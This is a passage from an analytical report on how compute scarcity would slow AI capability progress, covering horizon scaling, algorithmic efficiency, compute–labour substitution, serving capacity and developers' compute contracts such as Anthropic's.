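where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Using their estimate of 0.45 for $\gamma$ and an earlier estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 shows nearly equal rates. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

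A test of the model compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Models within each family share the same algorithms. A single value of $\gamma$ explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for the amount of training data. But the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

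Under OpenAI's own 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. For models that must succeed 80% of the time, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued, because more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slower growth. If the flattening is real, delays are much longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

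The proportional rule is more useful than the dates, which depend on a spending forecast that is now a year old. The paper's web calculator applies the rule to any compute path. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute, and the rule would fail if they could. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

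### Whether better algorithms can compensate

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. OpenAI's plans support his timing. Epoch AI reports that the company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If OpenAI grew from about 5.5 gigawatts to 12 that year, using chips that do 1.3 times as much per watt, its computing power would rise 2.8-fold, compared with fourfold in 2025. Its growth rate would fall by about a quarter, and released models would show the effect later because training takes time.

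Others expect better algorithms and AI-assisted research to make up for scarce compute. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with a possible range of two to six times. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies 3.5 times, but its confidence interval runs from 2 to 37, so it only weakly supports those estimates.

The next table uses the 3.5 figure to show what happens if a leading developer's growth in computing power falls from fourfold to the world's 1.8-fold. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

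| | Computing power | Efficiency | Effective compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 100% |
| Efficiency gains slow along with compute | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.1-fold | 42% |
| Efficiency gains continue unchanged | 1.8-fold | 3.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 70% |
| Efficiency gains compensate fully | 1.8-fold | 7.8-fold | 14-fold | 100% |

To compensate fully for scarce compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow nearly eightfold a year, which is above the top of the measured range. Even if algorithms keep improving at today's rate, AI progress slows by 30%.

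Efficiency gains may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Researchers replaced an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger models. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from training larger models, and if so, progress would slow if training runs grew more slowly. The 88% figure is extrapolated from experiments, so the exact share is uncertain.

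AI systems that do research could still speed things up if extra research work can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all. Suppose AI multiplies research work by ten while compute for experiments doubles. With an elasticity of zero, useful research can only double. With an elasticity of one and a two-thirds weight on labour, it rises by a factor of

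$$10^{0.67} \times 2^{0.33} \approx 5.9$$

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the simpler model, labour replaces compute easily. The other accounts for the growing amount of compute that experiments need at the scale of the leading AI models, and its estimate is close to zero, meaning that labour can barely replace compute. Which answer holds depends mainly on whether researchers can test an idea on a small AI model and trust the result on a large one. If every test has to be large, a company that doubles both its compute and the size of its AI models can run no more tests than before.

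AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and compute for experiments. A developer short of chips has to choose between running these systems, running their experiments and serving customers.

In a pilot survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The evidence so far suggests that progress will slow to between 42% and 70% of its earlier pace once leading developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips. The main reason this estimate could be wrong is that automated research might bring large gains.

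AI would keep progressing under a slowdown of this size. Slowing to 42% of the earlier pace would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 17. The horizon would still grow about sevenfold in four years, compared with more than a hundredfold at the earlier pace. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because flat spending would still add chips and companies can train new models with the compute they have. In the equation for $A$, constant compute for experiments also keeps improving algorithms, though by a smaller percentage each year.

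### Limits on training and limits on use

A chip shortage limits how many people can use a model before it limits how good the best model is. A developer decides how much to spend on training, but every new customer and every longer task adds to the compute needed for serving. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its available compute, while research takes most of its budget. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone and would have risen further with more chips. Patel expected Anthropic to have to turn demand away, and its profit margins to rise as a result.

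But serving models has become much cheaper. In March, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts to earn another $60 billion a year. At the ratio of costs to revenue in the first half of 2026, the serving needed to earn that $60 billion would cost about $9 billion, or $20 billion if all payments to resellers and marketing costs counted as compute. At his price of $10 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 1 to 2 gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than its predecessor, because of both lower prices and greater efficiency.

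A model that can do a month of work may exist for some time before there are enough chips for millions of people to use it. Anyone forecasting the effects of AI on jobs or the economy should therefore estimate serving capacity separately from what models can do.

### Developers with and without long contracts

Developers that signed five-year contracts before rents rose still pay the old prices. At $1.90 an hour for an H100, $10 billion a year rents about 600,000 of them. At around $3, close to this August's market rate, it rents 380,000. A lead like this lasts longer when growth in compute slows. A developer whose computing power grows fourfold a year makes up the difference in four months, while one growing 1.8-fold a year needs nine.

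Anthropic's prospectus shows the same advantage. The company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links this rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds that capacity, it buys short-term compute, which usually costs more.

Long contracts become a burden if demand weakens. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's large compute commitments would then squeeze its margins, since its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't leave most of its compute contracts simply because it needs less compute. One exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, which either side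 can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, more than Anthropic was spending on all its compute in mid-2026.

Anthropic could drop those chips in a downturn, but SpaceXAI could take them back for its own models during a shortage. A developer that relies on short contracts risks losing most of its compute this way. If chips became plentiful, it would rent them for less than rivals with long contracts, though those rivals would still have chips for training as long as they could pay.
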